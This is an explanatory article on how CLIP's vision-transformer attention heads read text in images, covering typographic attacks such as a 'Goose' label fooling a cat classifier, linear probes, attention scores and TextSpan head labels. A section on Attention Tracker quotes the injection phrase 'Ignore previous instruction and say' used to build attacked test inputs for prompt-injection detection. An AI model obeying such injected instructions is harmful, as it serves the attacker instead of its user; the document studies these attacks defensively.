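# Attention heads that read text in images: how they are identified and what they compute

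## How does written text in a picture reach a vision transformer's answer?

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and selectively copy information between squares. Some vision transformers learn to read during training, so a word on a sign, label or sticky note changes their output much as the object it names would. A small share of the heads seems to account for much of this ability. Researchers call these typographic heads or, in some papers, lexical heads.

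Most of the evidence comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP's image encoder also supplies the visual input to larger models that answer questions about pictures, such as LLaVA, so how it processes text matters for those models too.

### How CLIP matches pictures to words

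CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture $I$ into a vector $M_{\text{image}}(I)$, and the text encoder turns a caption $t$ into a vector $M_{\text{text}}(t)$ of the same length. The match between them is their cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(I,t) = \frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\|M_{\text{image}}(I)\|\;\|M_{\text{text}}(t)\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In each batch of captioned images, training raises the similarity of each image to its own caption and lowers its similarity to every other caption. OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs.

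The trained model can classify images with no further training, a procedure called zero-shot classification. The user writes each candidate label into a template such as "A photo of a dog", encodes each sentence as a vector, and picks the label whose vector is closest to the image vector. The picture affects the answer only through the image vector, so a word written in the picture can change the answer only by changing that vector.

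Reading text in images helps a model match them to their captions, even though the training objective doesn't explicitly require it. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran a text-spotting model over almost two billion images from LAION-2B, a public collection of web images with captions. About 55% of the images contained text, and in roughly 60% of those the caption repeated at least one of the words exactly. A model can then match a book cover to its caption by reading a word on it, without recognising a book. When Lin and colleagues painted over the text, the mean similarity between image and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. When they instead painted over areas of similar shape, taken from the text in other images, it fell only to 0.326. They also trained new CLIP models on subsets rich in captions that repeat text from the image, and these models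 learned to spot text but lost most of their zero-shot ability on other tasks.

The way LAION-2B was filtered slightly weakens the headline percentages. Its makers kept only image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored above 0.28, and because that model could already read text in images, the filter favoured captions that repeat printed words. The percentages still describe the training data for OpenCLIP, the open reimplementation of CLIP whose models are used in much of the research on single heads, but OpenAI trained its own CLIP on a different dataset.

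### Patches, the class token and the running sum

One of CLIP's image encoders, the vision transformer, follows the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). It cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into squares of $P \times P$ pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image with 16-pixel squares gives 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, the patch token, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position.

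The sequence also includes a class token, a vector that starts out identical for every image. Each layer adds information about the picture from the patches, and a linear projection then turns the token's final state into CLIP's image vector.

The standard sizes are ViT-Base (12 layers, 12 heads per layer, vectors of 768 numbers), ViT-Large (24 layers, 16 heads per layer, 1,024 numbers) and ViT-Huge (32 layers, 16 heads per layer, 1,280 numbers). ViT-Base therefore has 144 heads and ViT-Large has 384. Papers usually shorten the names to ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H.

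Each layer does two things in turn. Its attention block moves information between tokens. Its MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small two-layer network) then processes every token separately. Neither block replaces a token. Each computes an update and adds it to what was there before, and the accumulating total goes by the name of residual stream. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, unrolled this addition over all $L$ layers. If $a^l$ and $m^l$ stand for what the attention and MLP blocks of layer $l$ add to the class token, $z^0$ for its starting value and $P$ (from here on) for the final projection, then, leaving aside a normalisation step,

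$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P z^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P a^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P m^l$$

The image vector is a sum in which every block has its own term. These terms capture only direct contributions, but an early block can also affect the vector indirectly by changing the input to later blocks.

### Inside one attention head

The attention term splits further, into one contribution per head. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, write the computation out in a convenient form. Let $x_j$ be the vector of token $j$ as it enters the attention block. For every pair of tokens, the head computes a score for how much token $i$ should draw from token $j$:

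$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices that belong to this head, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the width of the small space it works in (768 divided by 12, or 64, in ViT-Base). A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1 over all the tokens that $i$ can draw from:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}$$

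A third matrix, $W_V$, extracts from each token a value vector $v_j = x_j W_V$, the content that the head is able to pass on. The head averages these vectors by their weights. An output projection $W_O$ then carries the result back to full width, and the block adds it to token $i$:

$$\text{contribution to token } i = \Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

For reading, $i$ is nearly always the class token. The head's contribution is then a weighted sum over patches, so we can ask how much of it comes from patches that contain text.

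In the formula, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which tokens the head attends to, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it passes on from them. A head could therefore put all its attention on the letters of a word and still pass on only their colour. By the middle of the network, earlier heads have also mixed information between patches, so the token at a given position no longer describes only its own square of the image.

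### Typographic attacks

Liu and colleagues' standard example is a photograph of a cat with "Goose" written across it, which CLIP usually labels a goose. Some heads copy information from the patches that contain text into the class token, which turns the image vector towards the vector for "A photo of a goose". CLIP answers "goose" if the image vector ends up closer to that vector than to the one for "A photo of a cat". Misleading text used in this way is called a typographic attack. Liu and colleagues formally define a model as vulnerable if, over a set of images, it is much more likely to report the written label than the pictured one.

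People noticed the effect almost as soon as CLIP existed. According to the contributor notes in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), Radford first observed that CLIP was learning to read and suggested text attacks as a research direction. Chelsea Voss then confirmed that the attacks worked and found versions that succeed on photographs of real scenes. The news site The Decoder reported the best-known case, in which CLIP mistook an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note for an iPod.

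The explanation at the time was based on single neurons. OpenAI described a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, to the printed word "spider" and to the comic-book character. Another neuron responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and dollar signs written over a photograph of a dog could make the model answer "piggy bank". OpenAI studied a version of CLIP built on a ResNet, a convolutional network, so these findings don't carry over directly to the heads of a vision transformer. They do suggest that a written word and the thing it names can share a representation late in the network.

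Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, asked whether visual and written concepts could be separated in the model. They first tested whether the image encoder alone would match a photograph of, say, a playground to a picture of the word "playground" on a white background. It chose the right word for 15.6% of photographs in Places365, a collection of scenes, and for 10.6% in ImageNet, a collection of objects. Guessing would succeed well under 1% of the time, so the encoder does connect written words with what they mean.

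CLIP can also read strings that have no meaning. The same researchers rendered random strings of three to eight letters and had CLIP pick the matching string out of 20,000. It succeeded for 61.8% of the nonsense strings, compared with 76.4% of real words. The nonsense strings were almost certainly not in CLIP's training data, so it must have some way of processing letters that doesn't depend on recognizing the word.

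Materzyńska and colleagues trained a matrix that maps CLIP's finished image vector of 512 numbers into a smaller space, with a penalty that kept the matrix close to orthogonal (roughly, a rotation that then drops some directions). A version trained to spell did best with only 64 dimensions. Another, trained to keep the object and ignore the written text, raised object accuracy on 180 attack photographs from 49.4% to 77.2%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 56.7% to 50.4%. Written and visual content therefore occupy partly separate directions in the finished vector. Because the method works only on that vector, it doesn't show which layers or heads put the written content there.

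### The test sets

Later research repeatedly uses four collections of attacked images. Three use words on Post-it notes: RTA-100, with 1,000 images, from Azuma and Matsui; Disentangling, the 180 photographs just mentioned, which cover 20 objects and 8 attack words; and PAINT, with 110 images, from Ilharco and colleagues. The fourth, ImageNet-100-typo, is synthetic. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) created it in *Dyslexify* from ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and 1,000 images per class. They printed the name of a wrong class at a random place on each picture, in Times New Roman, Georgia or Arial.

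The usual measure is object accuracy, the share of images for which the model still names the pictured object. Hufe and colleagues report these values for five unmodified OpenCLIP models (ViT-G and ViT-bigG are larger than ViT-H):

| Model | Object accuracy, clean ImageNet-100 | Object accuracy with overlaid words |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4% | 46.9% |
| ViT-L | 79.8% | 51.9% |
| ViT-H | 83.7% | 54.1% |
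| ViT-G | 83.2% | 46.7% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1% | 61.9% |

The overlaid words lower accuracy by 23 to 37 points. The drop does not shrink steadily as models get larger, since the largest model loses the least and the second largest loses the most. The models still name the right object about half the time or more, so on this test set they do not meet the strict definition, which requires them to choose the written label far more often than the correct one.

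On the Post-it sets, the unmodified ViT-L reaches 54.4% accuracy on RTA-100, 50.6% on Disentangling and 61.8% on PAINT. The last two sets are small, with 180 and 110 images respectively. At accuracies near 50%, the standard error is nearly 4 points for the first and nearly 5 for the second, so a gap of a few points between two methods on either set is weak evidence that one is better.

### Where in the network the word turns up

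Hufe and colleagues used linear probes to find out where the written word enters the class token. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity without changing the network. Here, each probe took the class token $h^l$ at layer $l$ and computed its prediction as a weighted sum of the token's entries plus a constant, $\hat{y} = w^\top h^l + b$. They trained two probes for each layer of each OpenCLIP model, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG, one to predict the pictured object in ImageNet-100-typo and the other to predict the overlaid word. The two labels always differ, so the word probe could not succeed just by recognising the object.

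Accuracy for the object climbs gradually through the layers. Accuracy for the word stays low through the early layers, then rises sharply in the second half of the network and exceeds 99% at the last layer in every model. If many heads each contributed a little at every depth, one would expect accuracy for the word to rise more gradually, as it does for the object.

Hufe and colleagues also compared probe accuracy before and after each block. Attention blocks consistently raised it, for both objects and words, while MLP blocks tended to lower it. They took this as a reason to look for the reading mechanism only among attention heads. The inference seems right, but much of it follows from the architecture. An MLP block processes one token at a time, so it cannot move information from the patches into the class token. It can only rearrange what the token already contains, which may make a word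 easier or harder for a linear probe to find. Any word that reaches the class token must therefore have come through an attention head. The probes show at what depth this happens.

It is harder to tell whether MLP blocks discard information or merely store it in a less accessible form. To investigate this, Hufe and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension, defined as the number of principal components (the directions of greatest variation) needed to account for 95% of the variance of the class token across images. In ViT-B, attention blocks tended to raise this number and MLP blocks tended to lower it, most clearly in layers 3 to 7, which fits the idea that MLP blocks compress information. But the MLP blocks at layers 9 and 11 raised the number, and the attention block at layer 11 lowered it sharply. These exceptions fall in the second half of the network, where the word information builds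 up, so the compression account is weakest in the layers that matter most for reading. Much of the variance may also be unrelated to either objects or words, which limits what this measure can show.

### What a probe cannot show

A probe can decode the word even if CLIP does not use it to answer. In *Dyslexify*, a probe recovers the word from the class token for more than 99% of the pictures in ImageNet-100-typo, yet ViT-L still classifies the object correctly in 51.9% of them.

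The class token can contain information that does not affect the image vector. In ViT-Base, the final projection reduces the class token's 768 numbers to 512, so at least 256 independent directions have no effect on the image vector, but a probe on the class token can still use them. The gap between what a probe can find and what affects the image vector may be wider in earlier layers, because later blocks can ignore or overwrite what the probe finds there.

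Probes can also succeed for the wrong reason. Hufe and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell ImageNet-100 pictures from versions with text overlaid. It separated the two perfectly, scoring 1.0 where chance is 0.5, yet it classed many original pictures containing real printed text as free of text. It had learned the look of the overlay rather than how to detect writing in general. The word probe has a milder form of the same problem, because telling apart only 100 class names in three fonts is much easier than reading. The nonsense strings of Materzyńska and colleagues are better evidence that CLIP can spell.

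To establish that a model uses the written word, researchers have to suppress a component and see whether the answer changes. Probes can't identify which component to suppress either, because they are applied to the class token after all the heads in a layer have added their outputs to it. In ViT-B, any of the twelve heads in a layer could have brought in the word.

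## Can a typographic head be found by where it looks?

A head can copy a word into the class token only if it attends to patches that carry information about that word, usually the patches containing the letters. Researchers can therefore shortlist heads by putting text at a known place in an image and measuring how much of each head's attention falls there. Hufe and colleagues built such a measure, the Typographic Attention Score. It uses only the attention weights, which the model already computes, so one pass over a set of images scores every head.

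### A method borrowed from prompt injection

The idea comes from research on language models. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) wanted to detect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in a document so that the model follows it instead of the user's. For each head, they added up the attention that the user's instruction received from the last input token, which has the most direct influence on the output. In some heads, this sum fell sharply when the input contained an injected instruction.

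To find these heads, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made an attacked copy of each by appending "Ignore previous instruction and say" and a random word. For each head they computed the mean $\mu_N$ and standard deviation $\sigma_N$ of its attention to the instruction on the normal inputs, and the same quantities $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ on the attacked ones. They kept a head if

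$$(\mu_N - k\,\sigma_N) - (\mu_A + k\,\sigma_A) > 0$$

They set $k = 4$, so a head passed only if attention on the two kinds of input hardly overlapped. About 0.3% of the heads in Llama3-8B did, or roughly three. On a standard set of short attacks, the average attention of these heads separated attacked from normal inputs with an AUROC of 0.986, against 0.821 for the average over all heads. (AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

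Hufe and colleagues replaced the last token with CLIP's class token and the instruction with the patches that contain text. They also left out the comparison between normal and attacked inputs, so their score measures how much attention the text receives but not how much the same patches would receive if the text were absent.

### The formula

For one head and one image $x$, let $a_0(x)$ be the attention weight from the class token to itself, and $a_1(x), \dots, a_N(x)$ its weights on the $N$ patches. If $M$ is the set of patches that contain text and $D$ is the set of images, the score is

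$$T = \sum_{x \in D} \frac{\sum_{j \in M} a_j(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j(x)}$$

The fraction is the share of the head's attention to patches that falls on text. The formula sums this share over the dataset, so with 10,000 images $T$ could be as high as 10,000. Dividing $T$ by the number of images gives an average share between 0 and 1, which is easier to interpret. This doesn't change the ranking of the heads or which heads are a given number of standard deviations above the mean.

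Hung and colleagues defined their measure as a sum of attention weights. But their public code computes a ratio, dividing attention to the instruction by attention to the instruction and the data together, as Kawasaki and Lee (2026) point out in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*. The typographic score has the same form.

A ViT-B with 16-pixel patches cuts a 224-pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid. If text fills the bottom two rows, 28 of the 196 patches contain text. A head that spread its attention evenly would put about 14% of it on those patches without being sensitive to text. A head that puts 60% there has about four times that share. Each text patch then gets 2.1% of the attention on average and each other patch 0.24%, a ninefold difference.

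The 14% baseline depends on the patch grid. With 14-pixel patches, the same image gives a 16-by-16 grid, and two rows make up 12.5% of the patches. A word narrower than the image covers fewer patches, which lowers the baseline further. Raw scores are therefore better for comparing heads within one model than for comparing models.

### The heads that stand out

Hufe and colleagues scored the heads on 10,000 photographs from Unsplash. The photographs contained very little text, and the researchers added some at the bottom centre of each, within the lowest two rows of patches. Because they knew where the text was, they needed no text detector to build the set $M$, and the baseline was the same for every image.

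Most of the 144 heads in ViT-B gave the text no special attention. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all in the second half of the network. Head 5 in layer 6 (counting from 0) scored highest. The accuracy of Hufe and colleagues' linear probes for the written word began to rise rapidly only after the layers with these high-scoring heads. The four larger OpenCLIP models showed a similar pattern.

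A few outliers alone are weak evidence. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, or about three of 144 heads. The outliers' position in late layers is stronger evidence, since nothing in the formula favours those layers.

Some match between the score and the probes is expected, since attention to text has to come before probe accuracy climbs. But the architecture doesn't require the most strongly text-directed heads to sit just before the climb, so the fact that they do is some evidence for the score. The probes still can't distinguish a high-scoring head from the eleven others in its layer.

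### Text that is always at the bottom

Most objections to the score follow from its formula and the choice of images, and only some are supported by experiments. For example, a head that puts 60% of its attention on the bottom two rows of every picture, with or without text, gets $T = 0.6$, the same score as a head that responds to letters. A model trained on web images could plausibly learn this pattern, because captions and watermarks often run along the bottom edge.

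Adding the comparison that Hung and colleagues made would fix this problem with the typographic score. One could run the same 10,000 photographs without the added text and subtract the resulting share from the original one. A head that attends to the bottom edge regardless of the text would score near zero, while a head whose share rose from 14% to 60% with the text would score 46 points. This requires one more pass over the images.

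Varying the text's position also helps. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, do this for their own score, which is based on the features in a head's output. They shrink each image by 20% in height or width and print a word in the freed strip, on a randomly chosen side. A head that always attends to the bottom edge would then benefit from the text's position in only about a quarter of the images.

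A head that attends to edges in general would still score higher, and results from Liu and colleagues suggest that this matters. They compared their ranking of heads with each head's causal effect, measured as the change in object accuracy under attack when they suppressed that head alone. On ViT-B/16, the rank correlation (1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.57 when the strips contained real words and about 0.55 when they were blank or a solid colour. On the larger ViT-H/14, it was 0.35 with words and 0.175 or less without them. So in the smaller model, the heads that react to text overlap with heads that react to borders of any kind. These figures are for a different score, but a score computed with all the text at a single edge is probably more exposed to this problem.

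The worry is weaker for the top-scoring head in ViT-B. Hufe and colleagues found that head 5 in layer 6 attends more to patches on ImageNet-100-typo, where words appear in random places, than on the original images, so it must be responding to something other than the bottom edge. They report this check only for that head.

### Would other images pick out the same heads?

Other features of the scoring images could matter besides the position of the text, such as its size or how cluttered the scene is. Attention Tracker had a similar problem. Kawasaki and Lee took heads chosen on the short synthetic sentences and tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark that places injected instructions inside the long, structured outputs of an AI agent's tools. The average AUROC over five language models was 0.57, close to guessing, compared with 0.97 on short inputs.

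Choosing the heads on AgentDojo itself raised the figure only to 0.62, so the choice of inputs explained only part of the problem. The selection rule keeps only heads whose attention to the instruction drops under attack, and it weights them all equally. When Kawasaki and Lee trained a classifier that could give each head its own positive or negative weight, it reached 0.94. In the one model they examined closely, the weights learned on AgentDojo bore little resemblance to those learned on the other datasets (cosine similarities of 0.06 to 0.17). The AgentDojo sample had only 51 inputs, and the results come from language models rather than image encoders, but they are still a good reason to check whether the same CLIP heads rank highest when the text looks different.

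Liu and colleagues came closest to such a check in their earlier paper on training-free localization. They recomputed the attention scores on a 0.1% sample of ImageNet's training pictures, then repeated Hufe and colleagues' procedure of switching off high-scoring heads. Averaged over five models, object accuracy on the three Post-it test sets was 1.5 to 3.1 points below the original results. Individual models differed by much more, in both directions. On the Disentangling photographs, ViT-H reached 53.9%, compared with the 72.2% Hufe and colleagues had reported, and ViT-G reached 75.6%, compared with 67.2%. The original search also tested heads on the full ImageNet-100 training set, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the attention scores.

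### Heads that barely look at the picture

The score's denominator includes only attention to the patches, so the score doesn't show how much the class token attends to itself. A head with 60% of its weight on text, 40% on other patches and none on the class token scores 60%. A head with 98% on the class token, 1.2% on text and 0.8% on other patches gets the same score, although the first head gives text fifty times as much weight. The second head still adds something to the class token, but nearly all of it comes from the class token itself.

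The second case can easily arise because softmax weights have to sum to 1. A head with nothing useful to copy must still put its weight somewhere, and it can put it on the class token. Researchers call this an attention sink. Averaging over images adds to the problem, because an image on which the head copies almost nothing counts as much as one on which it copies a lot.

Leaving $a_0$ in the denominator would fix this. This would multiply each image's share by $1 - a_0(x)$, giving 60% for the first head and 1.2% for the second. But it would also lower the score of a head that reads well and splits its weight between the text and the class token. Reporting both versions would be better than choosing one, since a large gap between them marks a head that is nearly idle.

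### Attention is not the message

The score uses a head's attention weights but not its value vectors, the content it copies from each patch. In their November 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues object mainly to this omission, because a head can attend strongly to a text patch while passing on information unrelated to the shapes of the letters. They argue that ranking heads by attention is therefore noisy and may reflect correlation rather than causation.

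Ranking heads by this score can mislead. Suppose one head puts 60% of its attention on text, but the vectors it copies from those patches have length 0.1 when they reach the class token, so together they contribute at most 0.06. A second head puts only 20% of its attention on text but copies vectors of length 1, so it can contribute up to 0.2. The score ranks the first head well above the second, though the second can contribute more than three times as much.

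The score can also miss attention that matters. Liu and colleagues note that vision transformers reuse some redundant patches to hold information about the whole image. Information about a word could then reach the class token through a patch of empty sky, and attention to that patch would not count as attention to text.

The November paper illustrates the mismatch with two pictures run through ViT-B/16: a boar with a neon sign that reads "cauliflower", and a melon with a sticker that reads "pot". In two of the late heads, the attention maps showed the text's location poorly, while maps that also took the value vectors into account showed it better. For one of the two heads, though, even these maps highlighted "cauliflower" but not "pot". Two chosen examples are too few to estimate how often attention maps are misleading.

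Hufe and colleagues partly answer this objection by using the scores only to decide which heads to test first. They then switch heads off and select only those whose removal improves object accuracy on attacked images. This ablation tests whether a head has a causal effect, which the score does not, and a head that attends to letters without passing them on should fail. But the search starts from the top of the ranking and can stop long before it reaches important heads that pass on text but score low.

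## Can a typographic head be found by what it adds to the image's summary?

Attention weights don't show what content a head copies. Researchers can measure this content in CLIP because the final image vector is a sum that includes a separate term for each head in each layer. Each term has as many numbers as a caption's vector, so researchers can compare a single head's term with the vector for "A photo of a goose" or any other phrase. Gandelsman and colleagues introduced this method, and most later work on labelling CLIP's heads builds on it.

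### One term per head

The attention block's term $P a^l$ in the image vector is a sum over the heads of layer $l$. If head $h$ adds $u^{l,h}$ to the class token, its own term is $c^{l,h} = P u^{l,h}$, and

$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} c^{l,h} + (\text{MLP terms and starting value})$$

Each head's term also splits by the token $j$ that the content came from, so $c^{l,h} = \sum_j c^{l,h}_j$.

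A normalisation step before the projection $P$ complicates this. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the class token's numbers, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. The step isn't linear, because $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depend on all the terms. But both are known once the model has processed an image, so Gandelsman and colleagues fold the factor $\gamma/\sigma$ into $P$ and divide the leftover constant equally among the terms. The sum is then exact for that image, although removing a head would slightly change $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

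The match with a caption splits in the same way. If $\hat{t}$ is the caption's vector scaled to length 1, the dot product $\langle M_{\text{image}}(I), \hat{t}\,\rangle$ is the sum of the dot products of the separate terms with $\hat{t}$. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the image vector, but this is the same for every caption and can't change which one wins. For a typographic attack, a natural score for a head is therefore

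$$d^{l,h} = \langle c^{l,h},\; \hat{t}_{\text{word}} - \hat{t}_{\text{object}} \rangle$$

A positive value means the head's term favours the written word over the pictured object. Researchers who study language models call this kind of calculation direct logit attribution.

Suppose that vectors had only two numbers, and that the caption vectors were (0.8, 0.6) for "goose" and (0.6, 0.8) for "cat". For a photograph of a cat with "Goose" written on it, the terms might be:

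| Term | Vector | Dot product with "goose" | Dot product with "cat" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (3, 1) | 3.0 | 2.6 | +0.4 |
| Head B | (1, 2) | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | (2, 2.5) | 3.1 | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| Sum | (6, 5.5) | 8.1 | 8.0 | +0.1 |

CLIP outputs "goose", which scores 0.1 higher than "cat". Without head A's term, "cat" would score 0.3 higher than "goose". The subtraction is needed because some terms, such as head B's, match "goose" fairly well but match "cat" better.

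Adding up $d$ over only the patches that contain text would give a counterpart to the attention score that also counts the content. (The length of $u^{l,h}$ is informative too, and Liu and colleagues use it as a trigger for suppressing a head.)

The difference score requires knowing both the word and the object in each picture. It can also miss a head that passes on the shapes of letters but not the meaning of the word, because that head's contribution may point no more towards "goose" than towards "cat". Gandelsman and colleagues searched for the phrases that best describe each head's output instead of computing this score for attacked images.

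### Which layers contribute directly

They first used mean ablation to narrow down where to look. This method replaces a term with its average over many images (here, ImageNet's validation set), which removes its information about the particular image. They changed only the terms in the final sum and left the computation inside the network unchanged.

Averaging all the MLP terms at once lowered zero-shot ImageNet accuracy by 1.1 points in ViT-L, 1.7 in ViT-H and 3.2 in ViT-B. Averaging the attention terms of all but the last four layers also made little difference, but including the last four sharply reduced accuracy. Gandelsman and colleagues concluded that these four layers supply most of the direct effect on the image vector.

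In a separate test, averaging out what the heads had copied from the class token itself lowered each model's accuracy by about one point. So a head that mostly attends to the class token probably adds little directly to CLIP's answer, even if its attention score is high.

All of these tests measured how well CLIP classifies objects in ordinary ImageNet pictures, where written words seldom matter, so they don't establish that text reading is concentrated in the same four layers.

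### How TextSpan labels a head

Gandelsman and colleagues' algorithm, TextSpan, takes a head and a large pool of phrases and picks a few phrases that together account for as much as possible of the variation in the head's output. For $K$ images with head outputs $c_1, \dots, c_K$ and average $c_{\text{avg}}$, it tries to find the set of phrases $\mathcal{T}$ that maximises

$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\| \text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - c_{\text{avg}}) \big\|^2$$

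where $\text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that the phrases' vectors can express. No formula gives the best set, so TextSpan builds one greedily:

1. Collect the head's output for every image and the text encoder's vector for every phrase. Remove from the phrase vectors anything that lies outside the space spanned by the head's outputs.
2. For each phrase, take its dot product with each of the $K$ outputs and compute the variance of the results.
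3. Select the phrase with the largest variance.
4. Subtract from every output and every phrase vector the part that lies along the selected phrase.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the set is large enough.

Because of step 4, a near-duplicate of a phrase already chosen explains little of the remaining variance. A head that added the same "letter" vector to every picture would never receive a letter label, because its output wouldn't vary along that direction.

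Gandelsman and colleagues ran TextSpan on the 64 heads in the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L, using a pool of 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT. To check that the selected sentences captured what mattered for classification, they kept only the part of each head's output that 60 sentences could express and replaced everything else in the image vector with its average. ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model.

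### The letter head in ViT-L

Head 8 in layer 22 (counting from 0) was the most clearly text-related. Its first five phrases were all "A photo with the letter ...", for the letters V, F, D, T and X. Other heads had such phrases mixed with unrelated ones. Head 11 in layer 23 began with the letters N and J but continued with "Serendipitous discovery" and "A fin". Three heads in layers 20 and 21 had a single letter among their first five phrases, and another had "Artwork featuring typographic patterns".

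Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, give a reason to doubt that head 8 can tell letters apart. They showed that TextSpan is a lightly modified version of simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, an established signal-processing algorithm that approximates data using a few directions from a fixed list. They then applied a closely related algorithm to only the first principal component of each head's output. For head 8, this one direction produced almost the same phrases as TextSpan had found for the whole output.

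A single direction can rank pictures by how much lettering they contain, but it distinguishes 26 letters poorly. The phrases for V, F, D, T and X may therefore be five parts of one approximate "contains letters" direction. The second principal component gave the letters G and J, followed by Monument Valley, a fantasy world and a labyrinth. The head's output therefore varies with letters in more than one direction, but the second direction also reflects other subjects.

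The first component may also capture only a small part of a head's output. In the late layers of the vision transformers that Basile and colleagues examined, it accounted for only about 10% of the variance for a typical head. The share may be larger for the letter head, but a label based on the top few phrases can still leave out most of what a head adds.

The label also applies only to the head's output at the class token. At the patch tokens, the first component of the same head gave phrases such as "vast natural landscape" and "An irregular shape", and only "italic text" was about writing. Individual letters appeared in the second component. This head's class-token and patch outputs differed more than those of any other head in the last four layers.

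Liu and colleagues argued in November 2026 that this kind of analysis has found little beyond the existence of letter-reading heads. That seems fair when it comes to reading. Gandelsman and colleagues did test one set of labels by ablating heads associated with locations, which made CLIP less likely to confuse a bird's type with its background. They did not ablate the letter head, so its label shows what the head's output varies with, but not whether CLIP's answers depend on that head.

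### Do other models have a letter head?

Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, labelled heads in the last four layers of six CLIP models. For each head they took the first five TextSpan phrases and had ChatGPT suggest a label for what the phrases had in common. Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet) then judged whether each phrase fitted the label. The Concept Consistency Score is the number of phrases, from 0 to 5, that all three judges accepted:

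$$\text{CCS}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbb{1}[\text{all three judges accept phrase } i]$$

One of the researchers checked 100 phrases by hand and mostly agreed with the judges (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was above 0.8).

Across the six models, 79 heads scored 5, and only one of them had a label to do with text. It was the same head 8 in layer 22 of OpenCLIP's ViT-L. Madasu and colleagues' lists include three more heads with such labels, all less consistent:

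| Model | Training data | Head | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | 5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | Layer 11, head 11 | Letters | 3 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | Layer 8, head 8 | Text | 3 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | Layer 11, head 8 | Word | 0 or 1 |

The five phrases for head 11 in layer 11 were the letters J, K and C, "A swirling eddy" and "awe-inspiring sky". The lists contain no text-related head for the other three models, which include OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. But the lists leave out heads that scored 2 or 4, so a head with four letter phrases could be missing.

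I would not take a low score, or the lack of a label, as evidence that a model doesn't read text. The score measures whether five phrases belong together, not how much text information a head passes on. A head that carries text along with colours and places could matter a great deal for typographic attacks and still score 1. Madasu and colleagues found that removing high-scoring location heads from a ViT-B/16 lowered its accuracy at recognising countries from 22.8% to 14.1%, but they didn't run a similar test for letters.

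There is even less evidence on reading outside CLIP. Most other vision transformers have no text encoder to supply phrase vectors. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) got around this for models such as DINO, DeiT and Swin by training a linear map from each component's output into CLIP's space. They tested eight kinds of feature, including colour, animals and locations, but none involved text, so their results don't show whether these encoders have typographic heads.

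They found that features and components rarely match one to one, since several heads may encode the same feature and one head may encode several features. They therefore replaced labels with a continuous score. To score a head for a feature such as colour, they took a few example phrases and measured how closely the head's output along those phrases' directions correlated, across images, with the model's whole output along the same directions. The same calculation, with letters or words as the examples, would rank every head for text, including heads with mixed labels.

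### Reading digits or counting things

One head can fit more than one label. The phrases for head 10 in layer 23 of OpenCLIP's ViT-L included "Image with six subjects" and "Image with four people", but also "An image of the number 3" and "The number fifteen". Gandelsman and colleagues labelled the head "Counting". Basile and colleagues described it as specialised in numbers, and found that its main directions of variation on ImageNet reappeared on MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The head might read digits, count objects or represent quantity in a way that covers both. We can't determine which from the phrases alone, because "three" describes a picture of the digit 3 as well as a picture of three dogs.

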